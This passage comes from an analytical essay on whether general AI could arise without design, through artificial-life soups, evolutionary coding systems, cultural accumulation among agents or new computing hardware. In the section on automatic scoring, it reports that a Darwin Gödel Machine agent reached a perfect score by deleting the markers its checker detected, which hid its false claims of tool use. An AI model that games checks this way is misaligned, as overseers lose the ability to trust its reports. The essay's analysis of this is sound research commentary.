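These figures also change the meaning of the original 40%. In a soup of 131,072 programs, 5 million tests correspond to about 38 epochs. Knierim and colleagues used a slightly different dialect, but if the original soups behaved similarly, replicators usually appeared early and most died out before they could spread, so a successful takeover took thousands of epochs.

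Knierim and colleagues then tested merging directly. They defined a merger as the copying of a run of bytes that had never been copied together before, and cancelled any interaction that combined too many pieces or built on too many earlier mergers. Replicators still appeared, though a little more slowly under the strictest of these limits. The replicators could no longer take over the soup, but the limit on the number of pieces would prevent this almost by definition, because a new replicator's first copy of itself joins many bytes that have never been copied together, which counts as a large merger.

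So in BFF, replicators don't need mergers to appear. Knierim and colleagues still believe that biology makes powerful use of recombination, but they no longer consider BFF a good model of it. Merging also doesn't ensure greater ability. Merged programs have more computing capacity, but they still need to divide the labour usefully and prevent one part from exploiting the other. The experiments with teams of agents show how easily the burden of coordination can outweigh the benefits.

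### What blind evolution would cost

Animal evolution produced general intelligence without a designer, so in principle a large enough simulation of it might too. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation that might take in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report on when transformative AI would arrive. One of her reference points, the evolution anchor, is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history.

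Nervous systems have existed for very roughly a billion years, or $3\times10^{16}$ seconds. Cotra assumed that about $10^{21}$ animals were alive at a typical moment, most of them as small as tiny worms, and that each performed about $10^4$ operations per second. The product is about

$$10^{21}\times10^{4}\times3\times10^{16}\approx10^{41}$$

operations, to the nearest power of ten. Cotra didn't expect AI to need this much, and gave the anchor a weight of only 10% in her forecast.

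In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that we can learn almost nothing about how much computation engineers will need from how much evolution used, because engineers will use different methods. This is a good objection to using the anchor to forecast AI in general, but a weaker one to using it to estimate the undesigned route, which would rely on something like evolution's methods.

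Even for that route, $10^{41}$ could be far too low. It includes the computation done by nervous systems but not the bodies and surroundings that a simulation would have to supply. Evolution's success on Earth may also have depended on luck. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that intelligent observers will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, even if it fails almost everywhere else. Standish makes a similar point about artificial life, which has no such guarantee of success. But natural evolution wasn't selecting for intelligence in particular, so researchers who rewarded useful intermediate abilities, as Avida's did, might need far less computation. They would then be designing part of the process.

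The research institute Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about $5\times10^{26}$ operations to train. Genewein and colleagues report that the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year for the past decade. If that continued, the largest runs in late 2026 would use about $3\times10^{27}$ operations. Cotra's figure is roughly 30 trillion times higher. Closing that gap would take another 22 years of fourfold annual growth, or about 77 years if spending stopped rising and only hardware improved, at 1.5 times a year. These estimates exclude the faster growth of "effective compute" because it includes better algorithms for training neural networks, which blind evolution would not use.

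Replication takes far less computation by comparison. The BFF soup produced its first replicator after about 2.5 million interactions. Even at 10,000 steps per interaction, that is $2.5\times10^{10}$ steps, about 30 powers of ten below the evolution anchor.

### Letting a language model make the changes

A random change to a program usually breaks it. A language model has learned from a lot of human-written code, so its changes are much more likely to run and to serve a purpose. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes and an ordinary program to evaluate them.

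The Zarankiewicz problem makes a good example. It asks how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can contain if no choice of so many rows and so many columns may cross only at ones. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies an open-source version of AlphaEvolve to it. In a system of this kind, a person starts by writing an instruction, a first program that builds grids and an evaluator that counts the ones and rejects any grid with a forbidden pattern. The system then repeats four steps:

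1. Propose: it shows a language model some earlier programs and asks for a better one.
2. Test: it runs the new program and passes the result to the evaluator.
3. Keep: it stores correct programs that score well.
4. Vary: it picks new parents from the stored programs, and doesn't always take the highest scorer.

The last step keeps the whole population from becoming versions of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The system can evolve several populations separately, or it can keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

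AlphaEvolve's developers reported a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best comparable method, which dated from 1969. They also reported a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which the mathematician Terence Tao co-wrote, describes new constructions for many other mathematical problems. For these problems, AlphaEvolve usually evolved a program that searches for a solution rather than the solution itself. Running the language model takes a lot of computation, but the search program it produces can try huge numbers of candidates with little.

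AlphaEvolve improves programs that solve other people's problems, while the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) at least partly improves itself. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

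Their system began with one simple coding agent and kept an archive of its descendants. In each iteration, the system picked a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined records of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. Zhang and colleagues kept weaker agents because one may contain an idea that proves useful several generations later.

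After 80 iterations, the best agent's success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several programming languages. The agents had added better editing tools, reviews of their own work and ways to handle long inputs. The system also did better than two other versions, one in which the original agent made all the changes and one that kept no archive, so both self-improvement and the variety in the archive seem to have helped.

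The harness evolved, while the underlying language models and the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring stayed fixed. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to modify themselves and to take the SWE-bench tests, and OpenAI's o3-mini to take the Polyglot tests. A better model can bring a similar gain. In the team experiments described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4, working alone and without an evolved harness, fixed 14 of 20 faults from SWE-bench Verified, though 20 faults are too few for a precise comparison.

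Later systems evolve more of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates agents by their whole line of descendants because the agent with the best score doesn't necessarily produce the best offspring. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the procedure for making changes in Hyperagents can itself be changed, and the gains extend across several fields.

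None of this is good evidence for the undesigned claim, because people chose the tasks, wrote the evaluators and trained the language models, which supply most of the general knowledge. Hughes and colleagues, who think superhuman AI must be open-ended, recommend combining open-ended search with models trained on human data. They expect these models both to produce useful variations and to recognise which ones people would find interesting.

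### Why the score has to be automatic

A run can produce hundreds or thousands of programs, so a person can't judge each one. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes many scientific problems as "difficult to solve but easy to evaluate". Such problems, including the Zarankiewicz problem, suit the method best. A good company strategy or a new scientific concept is harder to score, since the result may take years to appear and experts may disagree about it.

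A system can also reach a high score with little evolution. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, each run lasting 100 iterations. About 30% of the lines the language models added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier. The best program in a mathematical run was typically only six generations from the start, so most of the iterations went into branches that did not lead to it.

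Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of evolutionary runs on math problems and adjusted only the numbers in them, with 24 tests per program. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final score. In one geometry problem, evolution reached 0.521 in 100 iterations, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886. Evolution was still needed to find the structure of those programs, but ordinary tuning could have replaced much of the later work. AlphaEvolve's largest successes came from much bigger efforts, so these figures may not apply to them.

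Programs can also come to fit the evaluator rather than the problem. Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored programs from programming contests on hidden tests. For two of the four systems, programs that had improved on the public tests did worse on the hidden ones in at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system called ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests. In a more blatant example, Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program looked for, which left the false claims undetected.

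Evolving a general intelligence this way would require a score for general ability. Developers could combine thousands of benchmarks, but selection over many generations would also favour programs that exploit flaws in any of them. Once a program passed every test, selection on that score would no longer favour improvement. Taylor raised the same difficulty in 2015, when he asked how researchers could select for a chosen goal and still keep evolution going. Systems that write new tasks could delay the point at which programs pass every test, but a person or another program would still have to decide which tasks are worth solving.

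## Knowledge that builds up across a population

AlphaEvolve and similar systems improve because an archive keeps the best programs and later generations start from them. People do something similar without an automatic score. They copy skilled neighbours, add a little and teach the result, so a population comes to know things that nobody could work out in one lifetime. If AI agents could do the same, a population of them might keep getting more capable even if its individual members did not.

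### The argument from history

Evans and colleagues argue that each earlier leap in intelligence was social, so the next one will be too. In their account, primates' intelligence grew with the size of their groups, not with the difficulty of their habitats. Language then let knowledge accumulate across generations, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of that knowledge into institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. Language models are the next step, because developers train them on the products of these earlier stages. Evans and colleagues conclude that more powerful AI will come from richer societies of people and agents, and that policies against a single superintelligence may target something that will never exist.

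The claim about primates is the weakest step. Alex DeCasien and colleagues reported in 2017 that diet predicted brain size across more than 140 primate species, while measures of social life did not. Even if group size were the cause, the result would be larger individual brains. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes one theory of how this happened: living among clever rivals favoured individuals clever enough to manipulate them, until anatomy stopped brains from growing further. Larger brains are an improvement in individual hardware, and Evans and colleagues say the earlier leaps were not. Similarly, a model trained among many other agents could still become a single-system AGI.

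The scribe is a better example because the accounting system achieved something he didn't understand. But the system did only one job, so it isn't an example of general intelligence.

Evans and colleagues also appeal to major evolutionary transitions, in which separate units combine into a larger one, as cells did in the first animals. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) also favour a social route but point out that the parts usually become simpler in these transitions. Mitochondria came to depend on genes in the cell's nucleus, and the specialised castes of social insects have smaller brains. Intelligent parts may be more useful to the whole but are harder for it to control. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues treat human culture as an exception, since people move between overlapping groups and remain generally capable. We therefore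 can't infer from these precedents whether the members of an AI collective would be narrow or general.

The cultural ratchet has better support, and researchers have modelled it mathematically.

### How many learners it takes to keep a skill

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) tries to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost technology. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago, but these disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago. Henrich suggests that the island had too few people for learners to copy from.

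In his model, $N$ people try to copy whoever is most skilled. Copying is hard, so the most common result is worse than the original by an amount $\alpha$. Results also vary, with a spread of $\beta$, so a lucky few surpass the person they copied. In the next round, everyone copies the best of the new group. Average skill, $\bar z$, changes each round by

$$\Delta \bar z=-\alpha+\beta(\varepsilon+\ln N)$$

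where $\varepsilon$ is a constant of about 0.577. Copying errors pull skill down. A larger population pushes it up, because it is more likely to include someone who does unusually well. Skill grows only if

$$N>e^{\alpha/\beta-\varepsilon}$$

The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ measures how hard a skill is to pass on. When it is 7, only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the original, and a population with fewer than about 616 learners gradually loses the skill. (It needs fewer than 1,100 because an occasional large success can make up for several small losses.)

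| Difficulty of copying, $\alpha/\beta$ | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He left out children and older people and assumed that men and women learned different skills, which left about 800 learners for any one skill. By his formula, 800 learners could keep skills with a difficulty of up to about 7.3, compared with 8.9 for 4,000 learners. Easy skills can therefore improve while hard ones disappear. This fits the evidence that Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer during the same period.

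Because of the logarithm in the equation, each extra learner helps less than the one before. A million learners could keep skills with a difficulty of up to 14.4, which is only about twice the limit for Henrich's 800, although the population is 1,250 times as large. If AI agents learned this way, adding more of them would increase their ability only slowly.

### Whether population size explains the human record

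Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that people rarely copy the best performer. They cite studies of small-scale societies in which children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where learners copied only a parent or the most common behaviour, population size had no effect on skill. Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that a community would abandon a difficult technology as its members became less skilled. People who became worse at fishing with nets could practise more, eat other food or accept a smaller catch.

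Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best performer a fraction $p$ of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole right-hand side of the equation for $\Delta\bar z$ is multiplied by $p$. Skill changes more slowly, but the number of learners needed to keep it stays the same unless $p$ is exactly zero, so the reply seems right about parents. Henrich and colleagues also argue that the studies Vaesen and colleagues cite show people learning first from parents and then from anyone more successful.

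Field evidence gives the model less support. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a review by the archaeologist Mark Collard and colleagues, who found that more than two-thirds of tests did not support the population hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, environmental risk, such as the risk that food will run out, predicted toolkit complexity better than population density did. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits.

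Henrich and colleagues respond that a census often counts the wrong population, because the theory concerns the number of people who share information, which may include neighbouring groups. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory difficult to refute unless researchers measure contact between groups separately.

Population size also matters less in other models. Learners in Henrich's model can observe everyone, but *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution* (Baldini, 2013) gave them realistically small social networks and found that network size and the rate of copying errors usually mattered more than total population. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found a much smaller effect of population when it used Herbert Simon's definition of complexity, which depends on how closely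 a thing's parts affect one another.

Laboratory experiments give more support to the idea that having more people to learn from helps a population keep and improve its skills. In 2013, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had people learn an image-editing task from members of the previous "generation". Over ten generations, learners who could observe five teachers became steadily better, while those with one teacher did not improve. In a second experiment, which began with people trained to tie difficult knots, learners with one teacher lost the skill faster than learners with five. Also in 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of different sizes design virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. Larger groups lost less knowledge and made improvements more often.

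These experiments show that access to more people can help skills accumulate, at least on short tasks. Muthukrishna and colleagues varied the number of teachers each person could observe, so their results support Baldini's emphasis on networks as much as Henrich's on population. Neither experiment shows that population size caused the changes archaeologists see over thousands of years.

### What changes when the learners are programs

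A developer can copy a model exactly, which no teacher can do with a skill. In Henrich's equation, exact copying makes both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ zero, so average skill doesn't change. The copies keep everything the original learned, but to learn more they need a source of variation, such as different problems, random choices or deliberate experiments.

Programs can combine variation with a perfect record of what worked before. Suppose 100 agents try to improve a method, and their results vary as in Henrich's model with a difficulty of 7. A group of 100 people who had to relearn the method each time would lose about $1.8\beta$ of skill per round. The agents would find an improvement in about 9% of rounds and could keep the old method in the rest. They would never fall below their starting point, and population size would affect only how quickly they improved. Writing gives people some of this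 protection, but each reader still has to learn the skill.

This assumes that the agents can tell which method is best. In Henrich's model, learners can always identify the most skilled person, an assumption that Vaesen and colleagues criticized. Agents, like AlphaEvolve, need a reliable score to identify the best method. Genewein and colleagues call the difficulty of providing such a score the "evaluation problem" and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

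Agents can also share a memory, so a discovery by one is immediately available to all. This speeds up learning but may reduce variety if every agent starts from the same ideas. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models populations that develop separately and occasionally exchange members. People can then combine inventions from different populations into new ones. In this model, the number of cultural traits grows disproportionately with population size, unlike skill in Henrich's model. The benefit depends on each population having inventions the others lack, so a developer might do better to keep groups of agents apart for a while before letting them share.

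Developers can also collect records from millions of tasks and use them to train the next model. Every copy of that model then starts with lessons from all of those tasks, whereas people can't merge their experience directly. Genewein and colleagues compare this process with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that used search to find better moves than its first guesses, then trained on the results.

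The search matters because it adds something the model didn't already produce. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues warn that if developers simply train a model on its own output, it tends to stop producing rare cases. In Henrich's equation, this loss reduces $\beta$, the variation from which improvements come.

### Three forms of recursive improvement

Genewein and colleagues divide recursive improvement, in which AI helps to produce better AI, into three forms:

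- Genetic: AI systems improve the code, training methods or hardware from which developers build the next system. The human counterpart is genetic evolution.
- Memetic: AI systems produce things that save later effort, such as proofs, software tools and notes. The human counterpart is cultural evolution.
- Cooperative: agents specialise and so use fewer resources. They invest the savings in a larger group, which makes further specialisation possible.

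The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement was genetic, since its agents rewrote their own harness. The guide for translating Bun was a memetic improvement, because it saved later agents from repeating the thinking behind it.

Cooperative improvement is harder to find in current systems. Specialisation has to save resources that can then be used for more specialisation, so adding agents to a team isn't enough. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the human version with Albert Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days farming or hunting, even with all the scientific books he needed. But Einstein had limited time and couldn't copy himself, whereas a developer who needs two jobs done can run the same general model twice. Specialist models therefore save resources only if they need less computation for the same work.

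Present-day groups often gain by working in parallel, which can let them finish sooner without starting the cycle of savings and further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether cooperative improvement will become important for AI.

They also suggest that genetic improvement could matter much more for AI than it has for our species. Culture and cooperation drove most of our recent progress because human genes change slowly and people could not redesign their brains, but AI developers can change a model's design within months. I think this difference is the main weakness in the historical argument of Evans and colleagues.

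Evans and colleagues could rightly reply that the developers also work in a society. But if "social" progress includes a laboratory building a better single model, their argument no longer predicts that networks will replace such models.

### Agents as a source of new problems

A learner eventually runs out of things to learn from a fixed set of problems. Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with a one-player version of the board game Go, in which the player tries to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player discovers the best strategy, which is to place stones around the edge, there is nothing left to learn. With an opponent, the same board becomes a game that has occupied people for millennia.

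Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. One player finds a good strategy, the other learns to counter it, and the first has to adapt again. Neither has to explore for its own sake, because each runs into new situations while trying to win. Cooperation can also create new problems. If fishers overfish a shared lake, they might agree to punish anyone who takes too much, but then they have to decide who will do the punishing.

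An autocurriculum can also go in circles, just as rock-paper-scissors players can keep switching strategies forever without getting better. This can happen when a program loses the ability to beat its earlier versions, so developers often train it against a large and varied collection of them. Leibo and colleagues think cultural memory serves the same purpose for people, by letting them build on old solutions rather than repeatedly losing and rediscovering them. In their view, larger populations also create more competition and protect knowledge from accidents such as the death of the only expert.

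Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues apply this to the supply of training data. They argue that a model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which revealed the wave behaviour of light, could not have predicted its result. They conclude that AI has to generate new data, and propose that interacting agents could do so indefinitely through "compounding innovation", in which each innovation creates opportunities for the next.

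Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that existing multi-agent algorithms don't build up knowledge across a population. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the range of useful strategies shrinks as the players improve, and new experiences become rare. Imitation only spreads useful behaviour that already exists. They suggest combining competition, relationships, imitation and higher levels of organisation, because each has had only partial success alone, but they report no experiment that combines all four.

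The double-slit example is also better evidence for the value of experiments than for the value of societies. A million agents in a simulation based on older physics would not discover the result, while a single agent with a laboratory might. Other agents are a good source of new problems in games and negotiations, where the learner has to understand their behaviour, but they can't replace evidence about the physical world.

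AlphaZero is the best evidence that an autocurriculum can produce great ability, but it played against versions of itself and the result was one strong program. Its success therefore supports social training but not patchwork AGI. The case also comes from a small circle of researchers. Joel Leibo co-wrote both papers and *From AGI to ASI*, so their agreement shouldn't count as three independent judgements.

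### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in early 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as the largest public platform of its kind, with millions of agents that post, comment and vote. Evans and colleagues see it as an early glimpse of societies with billions of interacting minds.

The study tested whether living in this society changed the agents. It defines socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction with other agents, beyond the drift that would have happened anyway. If Moltbook worked like a human society, its agents should have gradually converged. Instead, the study reports a "stark divergence from human social dynamics".

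This casts doubt on the idea that knowledge will build up wherever enough agents meet, because agents that don't influence one another can't learn from one another. But the evidence is indirect. Agents could converge on the same slang without learning anything useful, or pass on a good programming technique while the rest of their writing stayed the same. A better test would track whether later agents adopted and improved particular techniques, and whether those agents then did better on tasks than agents without access to the site.

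Moltbook is harder to interpret because people set up the agents and can tell them what to post. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), an analysis of discussions on the site, cites a February 2026 New York Post article that said posts about an AI takeover in 2047 appeared to be trolling by people. It also cites an MIT Technology Review article that called Moltbook "peak AI theater". The site's most dramatic posts are therefore poor evidence of a culture that agents developed by themselves, though these articles don't establish what share of ordinary posts people wrote or prompted.

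With millions of agents, Moltbook has far more potential learners than any skill in the table above requires. But Henrich's model assumes that learners copy whoever performs best, and votes on a social network mostly show which posts are popular. A site where agents shared methods along with test results would come closer to the model's conditions for improvement.

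## Whether the physical medium of computation matters

Digital hardware lets programs copy themselves exactly and share a memory. Brains can do neither, but they use about as much power as a dim light bulb. Some researchers and companies therefore want to compute with brain-like chips, analog circuits or living neurons. Others imagine the world's computers working together as one machine.

### One program on many machines

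Digital AI is substrate-independent because a program is a list of exact steps that any general-purpose computer with enough memory can carry out. Genewein and colleagues point out that an operator could pause an AI for any length of time, move it to a better computer, or spread its parts across different kinds of hardware.

The time and energy needed for a computation vary enormously with the medium that performs it. A job of $10^{18}$ operations would take about four minutes at the speed that NVIDIA lists for 16-bit arithmetic on its current AI chip, Rubin. A processor that does a trillion operations per second would take almost 12 days, and a person doing one operation per second would take about 32 billion years. All three would get the same answer. But when a task has a deadline, a system that is too slow can't do it. For example, a program that needs an hour to plan each step can't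 keep a walking robot upright.

Whether consciousness is also substrate-independent is a separate dispute. The philosopher John Searle argued that a simulated brain would no more have a mind than a simulated storm would make anyone wet. Even if he was right, a computer could still find a valid proof or help a patient with a correct diagnosis without being conscious.

The physicist Roger Penrose raised an objection about what computers can do. He proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate, and he thought human mathematical insight depended on that physics too. Genewein and colleagues describe the opposing view, that a computer can simulate any physical process with finite resources, as widely accepted though not undisputed. Penrose's position on mathematics has also become harder to defend. Genewein and colleagues cite hundreds of AI-written mathematical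 manuscripts, many formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

The medium could also influence what a system learns. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who notes that people think much faster than they can communicate. He argues that this bottleneck forces them to form compact abstractions, which a computer with fast input and output may never need. Training on human text seems to pass on at least some of these abstractions. A developer could impose a similar bottleneck on a digital system, so the argument doesn't require a biological system.

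### How a chip compares with a brain

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how fast a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as a brain. Its main method assumes that the brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses (the connections between neurons), that each carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and that a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce a signal's effect. Multiplying these gives a range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ would be enough.

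Physics suggests an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least $3\times10^{-21}$ joules of heat. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the brain's consumption at about 400 kilocalories a day, or roughly 20 watts, so a brain can erase at most

$$\frac{20}{3\times10^{-21}}\approx 7\times10^{21}$$

bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, this is also the maximum number of operations. Carlsmith did not consider this argument airtight, but he gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain would take more than $10^{21}$ operations per second. He also stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

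NVIDIA lists 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2,500 watts per chip including its share of the other equipment. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* gives an all-in figure of about 1,700 watts per chip for the previous generation. The table compares these chips with Carlsmith's range for the brain.

| System | Operations per second | Power | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, low estimate | $10^{13}$ | 20 W | $5\times10^{11}$ |
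| Brain, central estimate | $10^{15}$ | 20 W | $5\times10^{13}$ |
| Brain, high estimate | $10^{17}$ | 20 W | $5\times10^{15}$ |
| B200, 16-bit arithmetic | $2.25\times10^{15}$ | 1,700 W | $1.3\times10^{12}$ |
| Rubin, 16-bit arithmetic | $4\times10^{15}$ | 2,500 W | $1.6\times10^{12}$ |
| Rubin, 4-bit arithmetic | $3.5\times10^{16}$ | 2,500 W | $1.4\times10^{13}$ |

On the central estimate, one Rubin chip using 16-bit numbers is four times as fast as a brain but does about one-thirtieth as much computation per joule. With less precise 4-bit numbers, the brain is only about 3.6 times as efficient as the chip. On the low estimate, the chip is more efficient than the brain. The chip figures are peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach.

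Memory may be a tighter constraint than speed. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the connection strengths in a brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step. Holding that much data in fast memory would take about 35,000 Rubin chips. But an AI doesn't have to copy the brain's wiring, and two of these chips could hold a trillion-parameter model stored in 4-bit numbers.

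*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that a superintelligence on present-day chips would need far more energy than civilisation can supply, though it doesn't rule out superintelligence in principle. The argument depends heavily on how much computation is needed for intelligence. The world generates electricity at an average rate of about 3.5 terawatts, enough for 1.4 billion Rubin chips. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, each chip could do the work of several brains. But if one brain took $10^{21}$ operations per second, the same electricity would support the equivalent of only about 5,600 brains.

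### Brain-like and analog chips

Ordinary chips use much of their energy moving data between memory and processor. Neuromorphic chips, which borrow features of the brain, keep memory next to the circuits that use it. Many also save energy by sending signals only when something changes, as neurons do.

Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, combines 1,152 such chips and simulates up to 1.15 billion neurons on at most 2,600 watts, about the same power as one Rubin chip with its share of a data centre. IBM's NorthPole is also brain-inspired, although it doesn't use spiking signals. In 2024, IBM researchers used 16 NorthPole cards to run a language model with 3 billion parameters and produced each token in less than a millisecond. This is good evidence that brain-like hardware can run existing models quickly and efficiently. However, NorthPole only runs models trained on other hardware, and Intel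 has not shown Hala Point training a leading language model.

Analog chips save energy by letting physics do the arithmetic. An engineer stores each of a neural network's weights as a conductance $G_{ij}$, which measures how easily current flows through a component, and applies the inputs as voltages $V_i$. The current on output wire $j$ is then

$$I_j=\sum_i G_{ij}V_i$$

which is the multiplication and addition that neural networks mostly consist of. The whole sum happens at once, in the place that stores the weights. The drawbacks are electrical noise, components that drift over time, and the energy needed to convert signals to and from digital form.

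In 2023, Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM used five analog chips to run a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights, with slightly lower accuracy than the digital version. They reported up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt, close to Rubin's 4-bit figure in the table, which covers a whole data centre. The comparison is rough because IBM used an older manufacturing process, but digital chips have also become much more efficient by using less precise numbers.

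Networks that run on analog hardware may also be impossible to copy exactly. Geoffrey Hinton pointed out in 2022 that if a network learns to exploit the quirks of one analog chip, its weights won't work properly on another. He called this "mortal computation", because what the network has learned dies with the hardware unless it first teaches another network. Such systems would have copying errors something like those in Henrich's model of human culture. Engineers can avoid this by training the network digitally and then loading it onto analog chips, as the IBM team did, but the training then requires digital hardware.

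### Living neurons

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) suggested that general intelligence built from living neurons might arrive before AGI. Its experiment, DishBrain, tested a much simpler ability. The researchers grew human or mouse cortical neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong.

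Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position. The choice of electrode gave its height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second, gave its distance. Neural activity in some areas of the chip moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down. The neurons received a brief, regular stimulus after a hit and four seconds of unpredictable stimulation after a miss. The researchers chose this feedback because of the free energy principle, the theory that living systems act to make their sensory input more predictable.

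Over 399 sessions, cultures from both species kept the ball in play longer in the last 15 minutes than in the first five. The controls did not improve. They included chips without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a paddle moved by random noise. The human neurons started worse than the random paddle and the empty chips, so part of their gain was recovery from a poor start, but they finished ahead.

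In a second experiment, only cultures that received both kinds of feedback improved during a session. Three days of play brought no significant further gain, which counts against the idea that they were building a lasting skill.

In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), 30 researchers challenged the claim that the neurons displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had used "sentience" as a technical term, which the original paper defines as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Brett Kagan, the lead author, also told Scientific American that the neurons showed no signs of consciousness. The dispute over words does not undermine the measured improvement, but adapting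 to one simple game is weak evidence for a route to general intelligence.

Living neurons may need fewer examples than software does. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compared DishBrain with three standard learning algorithms. The cultures did better when each algorithm was limited to 70 rallies, about as many as a culture plays in 20 minutes. This could matter when experience is scarce, as it is for a robot whose mistakes break things. It matters less in a simulated game, where software can easily play thousands of rallies. Most of the researchers worked for Cortical Labs, the company that sells the technology.

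Its commercial successor, the CL1, keeps neurons alive in a self-contained unit. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cortical Labs and its partners have switched on a rack of 20 units in Singapore. Each unit holds about 800,000 neurons, which last about six months, according to IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026). But Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* gives 200,000 neurons per unit, and a price of about $35,000.

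Cortical Labs says each unit draws about 25 watts. IO+ reports 800 to 1,000 watts for the full rack, including life support. Even with the higher neuron count, the rack draws about 50 to 60 millionths of a watt per neuron, more than 200,000 times as much as a brain does. At the same rate, a system with as many neurons as a human brain would draw about 5 megawatts. Larger units could share electronics and life support, so power per neuron may fall, but using living cells clearly isn't enough to match the brain's efficiency.

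A CL1 has also run the video game Doom. TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* describes plans for up to 1,000 units in Singapore. IO+ notes that nobody has published benchmarks that would allow comparison with ordinary servers.

### A computer as large as the planet

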